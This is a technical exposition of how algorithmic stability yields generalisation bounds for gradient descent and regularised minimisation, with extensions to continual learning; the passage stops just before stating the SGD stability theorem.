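# Algorithmic stability and generalisation bounds for gradient descent, on one task and on a sequence of tasks

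## Training loss, test loss and learning in sequence

A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one of its training examples barely changes the model it produces. A stable algorithm must perform almost as well on new data as on its training data, and the proof of this gives an upper limit, called a generalisation bound, on the average difference between the two. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is stable under conditions that are easy to state. More recent work extends the analysis to continual learning, where one model trains on a series of tasks and may get worse at earlier tasks as it learns later ones.

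### Risk and the generalisation gap

An example z is one item of data, such as an image together with its correct label. A vector w of parameters (the weights, in a neural network) describes the model, and the loss f(w; z) measures how badly that model does on z. The training set consists of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, which are independent draws from an unknown distribution. Two averages of the loss follow:

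Population risk: R(w) = E f(w; z), the expected loss on a fresh example z.

Empirical risk, or training loss: R̂(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(w; zᵢ).

Only the training loss R̂(w) can be computed, because R(w) depends on an unknown distribution. The loss on a held-out test set is an estimate of R(w). The generalisation gap is R(w) − R̂(w), so a positive gap means that the training loss underestimates R(w). (*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) subtracts in this order, while *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) uses the opposite order.) If w is fixed before the data arrive, the gap is zero on average. Training removes this guarantee, because the algorithm chooses w using the same examples that are used to compute R̂(w).

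A small gap alone is no achievement. A model that ignores its data and always gives the same answer has a gap of zero on average and may still be useless. The quantity of real interest is the excess risk, the amount by which R(w) exceeds the lowest population risk attainable in the model class. Let w* be parameters that attain this lowest value. Then

R(w) − R(w*) = [R(w) − R̂(w)] + [R̂(w) − R̂(w*)] + [R̂(w*) − R(w*)].

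The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second is at most the optimisation error, which is how far the training loss reached is above the lowest possible in the class. The third averages to zero over training sets because w* does not depend on the sample. On average, therefore, excess risk is at most the generalisation gap plus the optimisation error.

More training usually lowers the optimisation error. If it also widens the generalisation gap, the sum of the two is smallest at some intermediate number of steps, which is the basic argument for stopping early. Hardt and colleagues also split the risk this way because classical guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, which bounded the population risk directly, held only when each example was used at most once. Bounding the two parts separately removes this restriction, so the analysis can cover the many passes over the data that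 people make in practice.

### Gradient descent and the shape of the loss

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) starts from some w₀ and repeats the update

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇R̂(wₜ)

for T steps, where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters and η > 0 is the step size. Each step moves the parameters in the direction in which the training loss falls fastest, and each step requires the gradient on all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is cheaper. It picks one index i at random and uses that example alone:

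wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇f(wₜ; zᵢ).

SGD may draw the index independently and uniformly at each step, or it may shuffle the examples and run through them in order over repeated passes. In both GD and SGD, η may change from step to step. GD uses every example at every step with weight 1/n, whereas SGD with independent draws uses a given example in roughly one step in n, with full weight.

How far apart such updates can move two runs depends on the shape of the loss, and the theory relies mainly on four conditions on that shape. Each condition applies to all pairs of parameter vectors u and v, with the example z fixed and omitted from the notation.

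- Convex: f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩. The graph of the loss never dips below any of its tangents.
- γ-strongly convex: the same inequality with (γ/2)‖u − v‖² added on the right, for some γ > 0. The loss curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola.
- L-Lipschitz: |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖. For a differentiable loss this means that the gradient never has length greater than L.
- β-smooth: ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖. The gradient cannot change abruptly.

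Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes, is a good test case. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let every input vector x have length at most B, and let the loss be f(w; z) = log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)). The loss is convex, and its gradient is x multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1, so the loss is Lipschitz with L = B. The factor changes at a rate of at most 1/4 with respect to ⟨w, x⟩, so the loss is β-smooth with β = B²/4. If the inputs are rescaled so that B = 1, the constants are L = 1 and β = 1/4 for any number of parameters.

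The loss here is not strongly convex, because it flattens out towards zero on examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently. The usual remedy is to add a penalty λ‖w‖² with λ > 0, as lecture notes from the University of Washington do for this loss. The sum is then strongly convex with γ = 2λ. But the slope of the penalty grows without limit as ‖w‖ grows, so the penalised loss is Lipschitz only on a bounded region of parameter space.

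Common functions can satisfy some of these conditions and violate others. The function x² is 2-smooth on the real line but not Lipschitz, and x³ is neither smooth nor Lipschitz. The hinge loss max{0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩}, used in support vector machines, is convex and Lipschitz but not smooth, because it has a corner. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in the weights, so guarantees that rely on convexity do not apply to it directly.

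### Two ways to bound the gap

If we fix a classifier before collecting any data, its training error is an average of n independent zero-one outcomes, and by standard probability theory such an average is likely to be close to its expectation. The difficulty, as Zhao stresses, is that a learning algorithm chooses its classifier after seeing the data. Some classifiers in a large class will fit the sample well by luck, and the algorithm searches for classifiers that fit well.

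Uniform convergence is the older answer. It controls the gap of every model in the class at once, so that the choice no longer matters. For a finite class of N classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them has a training error and a population error that differ by at most

√( (log(2N) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Take n = 10,000 and 95% confidence. The formula gives 1.4 percentage points for a single fixed classifier and only 3.0 for a million classifiers simultaneously. But a neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a class of up to 2 to the power of 32 million models. The formula then gives about 3,300 percentage points, although the difference cannot exceed 100. Refinements replace the count N with subtler measures of the class's richness. The best known is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every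 possible way. Zhao shows that for networks with on-off units this dimension is at most of order p log p, where p is the number of parameters, and the resulting bounds are uninformative when p is far larger than n.

The second approach, stability analysis, does not require the bound to cover models the algorithm would never return. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) compares the two approaches. Uniform convergence bounds the probability that the largest gap in the class, sup over w of |R(w) − R̂(w)|, exceeds some threshold. Stability analysis considers only the gap |R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))|, where A(S) is the model that algorithm A returns on training set S, and bounds either its average size or the probability that it exceeds a threshold. To do this, it needs information about how strongly the algorithm's output depends on any single example.

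The narrower target is convenient, but in classical classification and regression it makes no additional problems learnable, because uniform convergence holds there exactly when some method can learn the problem under every distribution. Outside that setting, *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) constructs convex problems that an algorithm can learn even though the training losses in the class do not converge uniformly to the population risks. The paper also proves that a problem is learnable exactly when there is a stable algorithm whose training loss approaches the minimum as n grows.

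The difference also appears in rates. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) recalls a standard family of convex problems with d parameters in which uniform convergence cannot give an error bound below the order of √(d/n), where n is the number of examples. On the same family, projected SGD (SGD that pulls the parameters back into a bounded set after each step) reaches an error of order 1/√n. When there are as many parameters as examples, the uniform convergence bound therefore stays constant as n grows, while the algorithm's error still shrinks. A very large model class thus does not prove that the gap between training and test loss is large. Uniform convergence is still widely used, and *Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization* (2021) lists it beside stability as one of the two mainstream approaches.

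### From leave-one-out estimates to uniform stability

Stability entered learning theory through the practical problem of estimating a classifier's error without setting data aside. Training error is a poor estimate for some methods, such as the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training input. Each training input is its own nearest neighbour, so if no two inputs coincide, the training error is zero however bad the rule is on new data. The leave-one-out estimate avoids this problem. It deletes one of the n training examples, applies the rule with the other n − 1, checks the answer on the deleted example, and averages the results over all n deletions.

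Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, proved that this estimate is reliable for every rule whose decisions depend only on the q nearest training examples (the literature usually writes k). The mean squared difference between the estimate and the true error is at most a constant divided by n, under any distribution of the data. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, gave the explicit bound 1/n + 6q/n. The q/n appears because deleting one example can alter the decision at a new input only if that example was among the q nearest, which has probability q/n. For the nearest-neighbour rule with 10,000 examples, the root-mean-square difference is therefore at most about 2.6 percentage points.

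In a second paper of the same year, *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, Devroye and Wagner extended the argument beyond nearest-neighbour rules. For any rule that ignores the order of its data, the mean squared difference is at most 1/(2n) plus three times the probability that deleting one example changes the decision. The bound uses the rule's sensitivity to a single example instead of the size of a model class. A class-based analysis would have failed here, because the nearest-neighbour rule can produce arbitrarily complex decision boundaries and has infinite VC dimension.

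Bousquet and Elisseeff developed the idea into a general theory in 2002, covering the training loss as well as the leave-one-out estimate. They introduced uniform stability, which limits the effect of one example for every training set and every test point. This requirement is strict, but it makes the probability of a large gap fall exponentially. They showed that several widely used methods meet it, including support vector machines and ridge regression, which both minimise a training loss plus a penalty on large parameters. Such results mostly concerned the exact minimiser of an objective, and gradient descent stops before reaching it. Hardt and colleagues addressed this in 2016 by bounding the stability of SGD itself, step by step along its run.

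### Learning one task after another

Everything above assumes one training set and one distribution. In continual learning there are K tasks, each with its own distribution and training set of n examples. The model trains on task 1 for T steps, then on task 2 for T steps starting from the weights learned on task 1, and so on to task K. The weights at the end of task k are w⁽ᵏ⁾, and the population risk and training loss on that task are Rₖ and R̂ₖ.

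*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2025) describes an experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A network first learns to tell 0 from 1, and then the same network learns to tell 2 from 3. The gradient in the second task comes entirely from images of 2s and 3s, so nothing in the update rule keeps the loss on 0s and 1s low. If the changes that help with the new digits make the network worse at telling 0 from 1, the loss on the first task rises. This rise is called forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Practical remedies exist, such as mixing stored examples from old tasks into the new training data, but the plain procedure uses none of them.

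Test-time forgetting of task k is Rₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾) − Rₖ(w⁽ᵏ⁾), the increase in population risk on that task between the end of training on it and the end of the whole sequence. Train-time forgetting is the same difference with the empirical risk R̂ₖ in place of Rₖ. If the network's expected loss on fresh images of 0s and 1s is 0.05 after the first task and 0.40 after the second, its test-time forgetting of the first task is 0.35. Forgetting can be negative if training on a later task lowers the loss on an earlier one. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, summarise a whole sequence by averaging the expected test-time forgetting over all tasks except the last.

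Anyone who has kept the old training images can measure train-time forgetting directly. Test-time forgetting depends on the unknown distribution, so it involves the delayed generalisation gap, Rₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾) − R̂ₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾), which is the gap on task k after the model has trained on all K tasks. A bound on the gap at the end of task k does not by itself bound the delayed gap. In the digit example, the images of 0s and 1s determine the starting weights for the second task, so replacing one of these images can alter every later step, even though those steps use only 2s and 3s.

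## How stability bounds the generalisation gap

### Measuring the effect of one example

As before, A(S) is the output of algorithm A on the training set S. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the same set with a new example z′ᵢ in place of zᵢ. Algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if

|f(A(S); z) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z)| ≤ ε

for every S, every position i, every replacement z′ᵢ and every test point z. When the algorithm makes random choices, as SGD does, each of the two losses is an average over those choices. The data distribution does not appear in the definition, so ε depends only on the algorithm, the loss and n.

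Some algorithms fail this condition completely. One example is a classifier that fits its whole training set, evaluated with the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Replacing the training example (x, +1) with (x, −1) raises the loss on the test point (x, +1) from 0 to 1, so ε = 1, the worst possible value. Under this loss, ε is either 0 or 1 for any non-random classifier, because the loss takes no values in between. The theory therefore mostly uses continuous losses such as the logistic loss. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* mentions another option, the average zero-one loss of a randomised classifier.

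Argument stability measures how far the parameters move when one training example is replaced. An algorithm has argument stability α if ‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖ ≤ α for all S, i and z′ᵢ. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, then ε ≤ Lα, and most stability proofs for gradient methods use this bound. Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) introduced argument stability for linear predictors in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*, and pointed out that the converse fails. For instance, an algorithm could store the first training label in a parameter that has no effect on any prediction. Replacing the first example could then change the parameters a great deal without changing the losses.

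On-average stability replaces the worst case with the mean of f(A(S); z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ) over the position i and random draws of all the examples. It never exceeds ε, and it can be much smaller if the algorithm is sensitive only on rare datasets.

Each definition also has a leave-one-out version, which compares A(S) with the output on the n − 1 examples that remain after deleting zᵢ. If a deletion changes the loss by at most ε₀, a replacement changes it by at most 2ε₀, because deleting example i from S and from S⁽ⁱ⁾ leaves the same set. Stability under replacement does not imply stability under deletion. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and returns one fixed model for even n and another for odd n is perfectly stable under replacement, but deleting an example switches the model.

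### The swapping argument

Uniform stability bounds the expected generalisation gap. The proof is short and does not require convexity, gradients or a limit on the number of parameters. It uses a second set of independent examples z′₁, …, z′ₙ, drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

1. The model A(S) does not depend on z′ᵢ, so its loss on z′ᵢ is a loss on fresh data. For each i, therefore, E R(A(S)) = E f(A(S); z′ᵢ).
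2. The examples zᵢ and z′ᵢ are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging their names changes no expectation. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and zᵢ into z′ᵢ, which gives E f(A(S); zᵢ) = E f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ).
3. Averaging both equations over i and subtracting the second from the first gives

E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[f(A(S); z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)].

The right-hand side is the on-average stability, so, as Zhao stresses, on-average stability and the expected generalisation gap are exactly equal. Each term compares a model that has not trained on z′ᵢ with one that has. Under uniform stability no term is larger than ε in size, and hence

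|E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))]| ≤ ε.

The last step can make the bound loose, as a small example shows. Suppose each example z is a number between 0 and 1, the algorithm returns the average w of the n training examples, and the loss is (w − z)². Replacing one training example moves the average by at most 1/n and changes the loss by less than 2/n, so the expected gap is less than 2/n. If the examples are fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1, the expected gap is exactly 1/(2n). With 100 training examples, the expected gap is 0.005 and the bound is 0.02.

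### Regularised loss minimisation

The classic application is to an algorithm that minimises the training loss plus a penalty,

F(w) = R̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where each loss f is convex and L-Lipschitz. The penalty here is half the λ‖w‖² used for logistic regression above, so F is λ-strongly convex. Let w minimise the objective F for S, let w′ minimise the corresponding objective F′ for S⁽ⁱ⁾, and let d = ‖w − w′‖. Moving a distance d away from the minimiser of a λ-strongly convex function raises it by at least (λ/2)d², so

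F(w′) − F(w) ≥ (λ/2)d² and F′(w) − F′(w′) ≥ (λ/2)d².

Now add the two inequalities. The objectives share the penalty and n − 1 of the losses, and these cancel. Only the losses on zᵢ and z′ᵢ remain:

λd² ≤ (1/n)[f(w′; zᵢ) − f(w; zᵢ)] + (1/n)[f(w; z′ᵢ) − f(w′; z′ᵢ)] ≤ 2Ld/n.

Therefore d ≤ 2L/(λn), which is the argument stability, and ε ≤ Ld ≤ 2L²/(λn). Zhao works with only one of the two objectives and obtains the same result with a 4 in place of the 2.

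For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, L = 1. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.1 the bound is ε ≤ 0.002, and with λ = 0.001 it is ε ≤ 0.2. A larger penalty gives more stability, but it also pulls the parameters towards zero and so worsens the fit. To see the balance, let w* be the best parameters and suppose ‖w*‖ ≤ D. Since A(S) minimises F, its training loss is at most F(w*), and so

E R(A(S)) ≤ E R̂(A(S)) + ε ≤ R(w*) + (λ/2)D² + 2L²/(λn).

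Choosing λ = 2L/(D√n) makes the last two terms equal and bounds the expected excess risk by 2LD/√n. With L = D = 1 and n = 10,000, λ is 0.02, ε is 0.01 and the expected excess risk is at most 0.02. Here ε equals 1/√n, which is much larger than 1/n, and that difference caused most of the difficulty in what follows.

### From the average to a single training set

A practitioner has only one training set, and a bound on the average gap allows large positive gaps on some sets and large negative gaps on others. Markov's inequality does not apply to the gap, because the gap can be negative. It does apply to excess risk, which is never negative, but an expected excess of 0.02 then guarantees only that the excess is below 0.4 with 95% confidence. High confidence matters even more when someone trains many models and keeps the best. For a union bound to cover 1,000 gaps simultaneously with 95% confidence,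 the bound on each gap may fail with probability at most 0.00005.

Bousquet and Elisseeff gave the first general bound of this kind in 2002. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and M. Replacing one training example changes R(A(S)) by at most ε and R̂(A(S)) by at most ε + M/n, so the gap changes by at most 2ε + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality states that a function of n independent variables stays close to its mean if no single variable can change it much. It gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

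R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S)) ≤ ε + (2ε + M/n)√(n log(1/δ)/2).

(The original constants in front of ε are twice as large, because Bousquet and Elisseeff defined stability by deletion.) If ε is about 1/n, the right-hand side is of order 1/√n, the same as the error in estimating the risk of a fixed model. If ε = 1/√n, the factor √n cancels it, and with M = 1 and δ = 0.05 the bound stays above 2.4 however large n is, although the gap can never exceed 1. Regularised minimisation with the best penalty has ε of order 1/√n, so the bound was useless for it.

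Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, explain where the 2002 argument loses the factor √n. Up to an error of 2ε, the gap is an average of n terms g₁, …, gₙ. The term gᵢ is the population risk minus the loss on zᵢ for a model trained with a fresh example in place of zᵢ, averaged over that fresh example. Changing any one of the other n − 1 examples can move gᵢ by up to 2ε, so gᵢ may fluctuate by about ε√n. These fluctuations are almost uncorrelated, because gᵢ has mean zero given the other examples, and so the expected product of gᵢ and gⱼ is at most 4ε² for i ≠ j. Averaging the n terms therefore shrinks the part of the fluctuation due to stability from order ε√n to order ε. The 2002 argument misses this reduction because it in effect adds the fluctuations as if they all rose and fell together.

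### Removing the factor √n

In 2018, *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* gave the first improvement, a high-probability bound of order √((ε + 1/n) log(1/δ)) for losses between 0 and 1, which tends to zero whenever ε does. The original proof uses ideas from differential privacy, a theory of algorithms whose output reveals little about any one record. It considers many independent runs and uses a stable rule to select one with nearly the largest gap. The same paper bounds the mean squared gap by 16ε² + 2/n, so the gap is typically at most of order ε + 1/√n.

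A simpler derivation appears in Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*. They bound the gap by working with a smaller dataset of n′ examples, for which the 2002 argument gives about ε√n′ + 1/√n′. At n′ = 1/ε this equals 2√ε, which recovers the 2018 rate. They then subtract the mean of the loss, cut off its extreme values and repeat the step on the narrower range that remains. The recursion has about log n levels, and the final bound is of order

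ε log n · log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n).

With λ of order log n/√n, regularised minimisation has excess risk of order log(n/δ)/√n with probability 1 − δ. Up to a logarithmic factor, this settled a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that the rate known in expectation also holds with high probability.

Bousquet and colleagues shortened the proof and reduced the stability term to ε log n · log(1/δ). They group the examples into blocks of size 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n, and average out one block size at a time. Within a block, the relevant terms are independent once the examples outside it are fixed, so each block size contributes the same amount, of order ε log(1/δ). The remaining log n factor comes only from adding these contributions over about log₂ n block sizes. They asked whether this factor is necessary and whether a real learning algorithm could match the rest of the bound.

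Two papers of August 2026 answered these questions. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that the factor log n is unnecessary. For any ε-uniformly stable algorithm with losses between 0 and M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))| ≤ e[33ε log(e²/δ) + M√((2/n) log(e²/δ))],

where e ≈ 2.718. The proof splits each gᵢ into a part that depends on zᵢ alone and a part that captures the interaction between examples. It handles the interaction first for examples that are random signs, in a single step without block sizes. To pass to general data, it pairs each example with an independent copy and lets a coin flip choose between them.

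The table compares the bounds at the balance point found above, where n = 10,000, ε = 0.01, M = 1 and δ = 0.05. The third column sets all constants to 1, so it compares only the rates. The last column uses the constants from the proofs.

| Source | Order of the bound | Constants set to 1 | Constants from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | ε√(n log(1/δ)) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 1.75 | 2.5 |
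| *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* | √(ε log(1/δ)) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.19 | 2.6 |
| Feldman and Vondrák | ε log n · log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 1.14 | unspecified |
| Bousquet and colleagues | ε log n · log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.29 | 65 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | ε log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.047 | 4.6 |

The rates improved greatly, though not steadily. At this n, the square-root bound of 2018 is still smaller than the two that followed it. With the proved constants, every bound in the table exceeds 1, so none is informative for a loss between 0 and 1, whose gap cannot exceed 1 anyway. If ε = 1/√n, the August bound drops below 1 only when n exceeds about 209,000. At the table's n, the mean-square bound of 2018 gives a typical gap of at most 0.042, and Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a gap of at most 0.19 with 95% confidence. With these constants, the August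 bound is smaller than the Chebyshev bound only for failure probabilities below roughly 1 in 80,000.

Liu and colleagues (2017) used argument stability to prove a better guarantee for linear models. If the argument stability is α, the learned parameters stay within about α√n of their average. Uniform convergence over a ball of that radius then bounds the generalisation gap by about α√n/√n = α. For regularised logistic regression at the balance point, if the loss also stays between 0 and 1, their bound is 0.073 with all constants included. The argument requires the loss to depend on the parameters through a linear function of the input, so it does not extend to neural networks.

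All of these results require independent examples from a single distribution. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (Zheng, Wu and Li, 2023) studies a common case where this does not hold, in which a generative model trained on the real examples adds synthetic ones. The synthetic examples depend on the real ones and follow a different distribution, so the bound needs an extra term for the distance between the two distributions.

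### Whether the rate is final

An upper bound on the gap might be larger than the gap of any algorithm. Earlier work had shown that a gap of order ε + M/√n can occur with constant probability, which left open whether the factor log(1/δ) on ε is necessary. The known examples where this factor appears did not settle the question, because they involved quantities as large as nε, which a loss bounded between 0 and M cannot produce.

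Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, the other August paper, constructed a learning algorithm that removes this obstacle. There are universal constants c₀ and c₁ such that the following holds for all sufficiently large n, every M and every ε between 0 and M. One deterministic, ε-uniformly stable algorithm, with absolute loss between 0 and M, satisfies

P( R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S)) ≥ c₁ min{M, εp + M√(p/n)} ) ≥ e^(−p)

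for all p from 1 to c₀n at once. Here p plays the role of log(1/δ), so 95% confidence corresponds to p ≈ 3.

The algorithm's inputs have a huge number of random features, each equal to +1 or −1. The algorithm sums each feature over the training set and gives the feature a weight only if the sum is extremely high. Replacing one example changes each sum by at most 2 and each weight by at most ε, so the algorithm is stable however many features there are. With enough features, one of them occasionally reaches an extreme sum by chance. The algorithm then lowers its loss on the training inputs by an amount of order εp, but does not lower its loss on fresh inputs. Using features with different thresholds covers all values of p in one problem.

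Together, the two August papers settle the rate up to constant factors. At failure probability e^(−p), the largest possible gap of an ε-uniformly stable algorithm is of order min{M, εp + M√(p/n)}. In November, *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) proved matching upper and lower bounds for every n and every p ≥ 1, removing the earlier restrictions to large n and p ≤ c₀n.

The best numerical constants remain unknown, and the table shows how much they matter. The lower bound covers the worst case over all stable algorithms, and Dewasurendra's example needs a number of features that grows exponentially with n. A particular method such as gradient descent may well have a smaller gap, but proving this requires more information about the method than its value of ε.

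### Excess risk of order 1/n

The term M√(1/n) in these bounds is the error in estimating the risk of a fixed model. It does not depend on stability and is present even for an algorithm that ignores its data. Regularised minimisation with a fixed λ has ε of order 1/n, so this sampling term dominates the bound. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) showed that bounds on the excess risk can avoid the term.

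For the excess risk of a learned model w, only the difference f(w; z) − f(w*; z) has to be estimated well. A lucky sample that makes every model look good does no harm. The method needs this difference to vary little when w is nearly optimal. Formally, it requires a constant b such that

E[(f(w; z) − f(w*; z))²] ≤ b(R(w) − R(w*)) for every w,

which is known as the Bernstein condition. Losses that are L-Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex on a convex set satisfy it. The left-hand side is at most L²‖w − w*‖² by the Lipschitz property, and ‖w − w*‖² is at most (2/λ)(R(w) − R(w*)) by strong convexity, so b = 2L²/λ works.

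Leaving logarithms and constants aside, let x be the excess risk of the model that minimises the training loss. An average of n differences with variance at most bx fluctuates by about √(bx/n), and hence

x ≤ ε + √(bx/n) ≤ ε + x/2 + b/(2n),

which rearranges to x ≤ 2ε + b/n. The slow term has gone, because the fluctuation shrinks along with the excess risk. For strongly convex Lipschitz losses, both ε and b/n are of order L²/(λn). The full theorem of Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, an excess risk of order

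L² log n · log(1/δ)/(λn).

The rate for these losses is therefore (log n)/n, despite the paper's title. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed this log n as well in their November paper. With L = 1, λ = 0.1, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and constants set to 1, removing it lowers the bound from 0.028 to 0.003.

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy show that projected full-batch gradient descent achieves their rate without exact minimisation, after about n² steps, or about log n steps if the loss is also β-smooth. The fast rate does require curvature in the original loss. If that loss is merely convex and the curvature comes from an added penalty, λ has to shrink like 1/√n to keep the penalty from distorting the answer, and L²/(λn) is then of order 1/√n again.

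### Learning without uniform convergence

The swapping identity also explains one direction of the theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that links learnability to stability. The expected excess risk of any algorithm equals its on-average stability plus the expected value of R̂(A(S)) − R̂(w*), so the excess risk vanishes if on-average stability tends to zero and the training loss approaches its minimum. The other, harder direction is that every learnable problem has such an algorithm. As Liu and colleagues note, the theorem uses on-average, replace-one stability, not the stricter uniform stability.

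The learnable problems without uniform convergence that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed follow a simple pattern. Let the parameters w lie in the unit ball of a space with infinitely many coordinates. An example consists of a point x in the ball and a mask m, which is a sequence of zeros and ones. The loss is the distance from w to x, counting only the coordinates that the mask selects:

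f(w; (x, m)) = √( Σⱼ mⱼ(wⱼ − xⱼ)² ).

This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz. Suppose x is always the origin and fair coin flips determine the entries of the mask. For any n, a given coordinate is missing from all n masks with probability 2^(−n). Since there are infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate j is missing from all of them with probability 1. Let w be the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Its training loss is 0 and its population risk is 1/2. The largest gap in the class is therefore at least 1/2 for every n, and an algorithm that only minimises the training loss might return w.

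Regularised minimisation still learns the problem. The bound of 2LD/√n derived above does not depend on the number of coordinates. Here L = D = 1, so with 10,000 examples the expected excess risk is at most 0.02 under any distribution of points and masks. Uniform convergence still fails when the penalty is built into the loss, because the term (λ/2)‖w‖² appears in both the population risk and the training loss and cancels from the gap. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy therefore could not have proved their result for strongly convex losses by uniform convergence, even though the algorithm they analyse only minimises the training loss.

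## Stability of gradient descent on convex losses, and early stopping

The previous section's bounds on the generalisation gap take ε as given. Hardt and colleagues bound ε for gradient descent by comparing two runs step by step, and the runs may stop after any number of steps. Their argument requires the loss on every example to be convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth.

### Two runs with the same random choices

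Suppose we run SGD on a training set S and on S⁽ⁱ⁾, which has z′ᵢ in place of zᵢ, from the same starting point w₀ and with the same sequence of random indices. Let wₜ and w′ₜ be the parameters of the two runs after t steps, and let dₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖. The runs stay identical until SGD first draws the index i. If the draws are independent, the probability that this has not happened after n steps is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n.

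The two runs can share their random choices because uniform stability compares their average losses, and the difference between these averages is the same whether or not the runs share their randomness. Because the loss is L-Lipschitz, this difference is at most L times the expected distance, so it is enough to bound how fast dₜ grows.

With probability 1/n, SGD draws i, and the two runs step on different examples. Every gradient has norm at most L, so each run moves by at most ηL and the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL. With probability 1 − 1/n, SGD draws another index, and both runs step on the same example from different points. There are so many of these shared steps that even a small expansion at each one would compound. If each step increased the distance by 0.1%, a single pass over 10,000 examples would multiply an early difference by about 22,000.

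### Why a shared step does not push the runs apart

A gradient step with step size η > 0 on a convex, β-smooth loss f is non-expansive if η ≤ 2/β, meaning that the map G(u) = u − η∇f(u) satisfies ‖G(u) − G(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ for all u and v. For example, if f(w) = (β/2)w² in one dimension, a step multiplies w by 1 − ηβ. It therefore multiplies the distance between any two points by |1 − ηβ|, which is at most 1 exactly when η ≤ 2/β. With η = 3/β, each step would overshoot the minimum and double the distance.

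The general proof rests on an inequality known as co-coercivity, which appears with many related results in the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023):

⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ ≥ (1/β)‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖².

It has a short proof.

1. Fix u and let h(x) = f(x) − ⟨∇f(u), x⟩. This function is convex and β-smooth, and its gradient is zero at u, so u minimises it.
2. A gradient step of size 1/β from v lowers h by at least ‖∇h(v)‖²/(2β), and it cannot take h below its minimum h(u). Hence h(u) ≤ h(v) − ‖∇f(v) − ∇f(u)‖²/(2β).
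3. Exchange u and v to get a second inequality, and add the two. The values of f cancel, which leaves co-coercivity.

Now expand the squared distance after one step and apply the inequality to the middle term:

‖G(u) − G(v)‖² = ‖u − v‖² − 2η⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ + η²‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²
≤ ‖u − v‖² − η(2/β − η)‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖².

When the step size η is at most 2/β, the subtracted term is nonnegative, so the distance cannot grow. In logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, β is 1/4, so η can be as large as 8.

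This argument requires the loss to be both convex and smooth. A gradient step on the non-convex function −(β/2)w² multiplies the distance between two points by 1 + ηβ, so neural networks, whose losses are generally non-convex, need a different argument. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) gives separate bounds for losses with corners, such as the hinge loss.

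### The bound for SGD

Let ηₜ be the step size at step t. The draw at each step is independent of the distance so far, so the two cases combine into

E[dₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − 1/n) E[dₜ] + (1/n)(E[dₜ] + 2ηₜL) = E[dₜ] + 2ηₜL/n.

The distance starts at zero. Adding up the T increments and multiplying by L gives the theorem of Hardt and colleagues:

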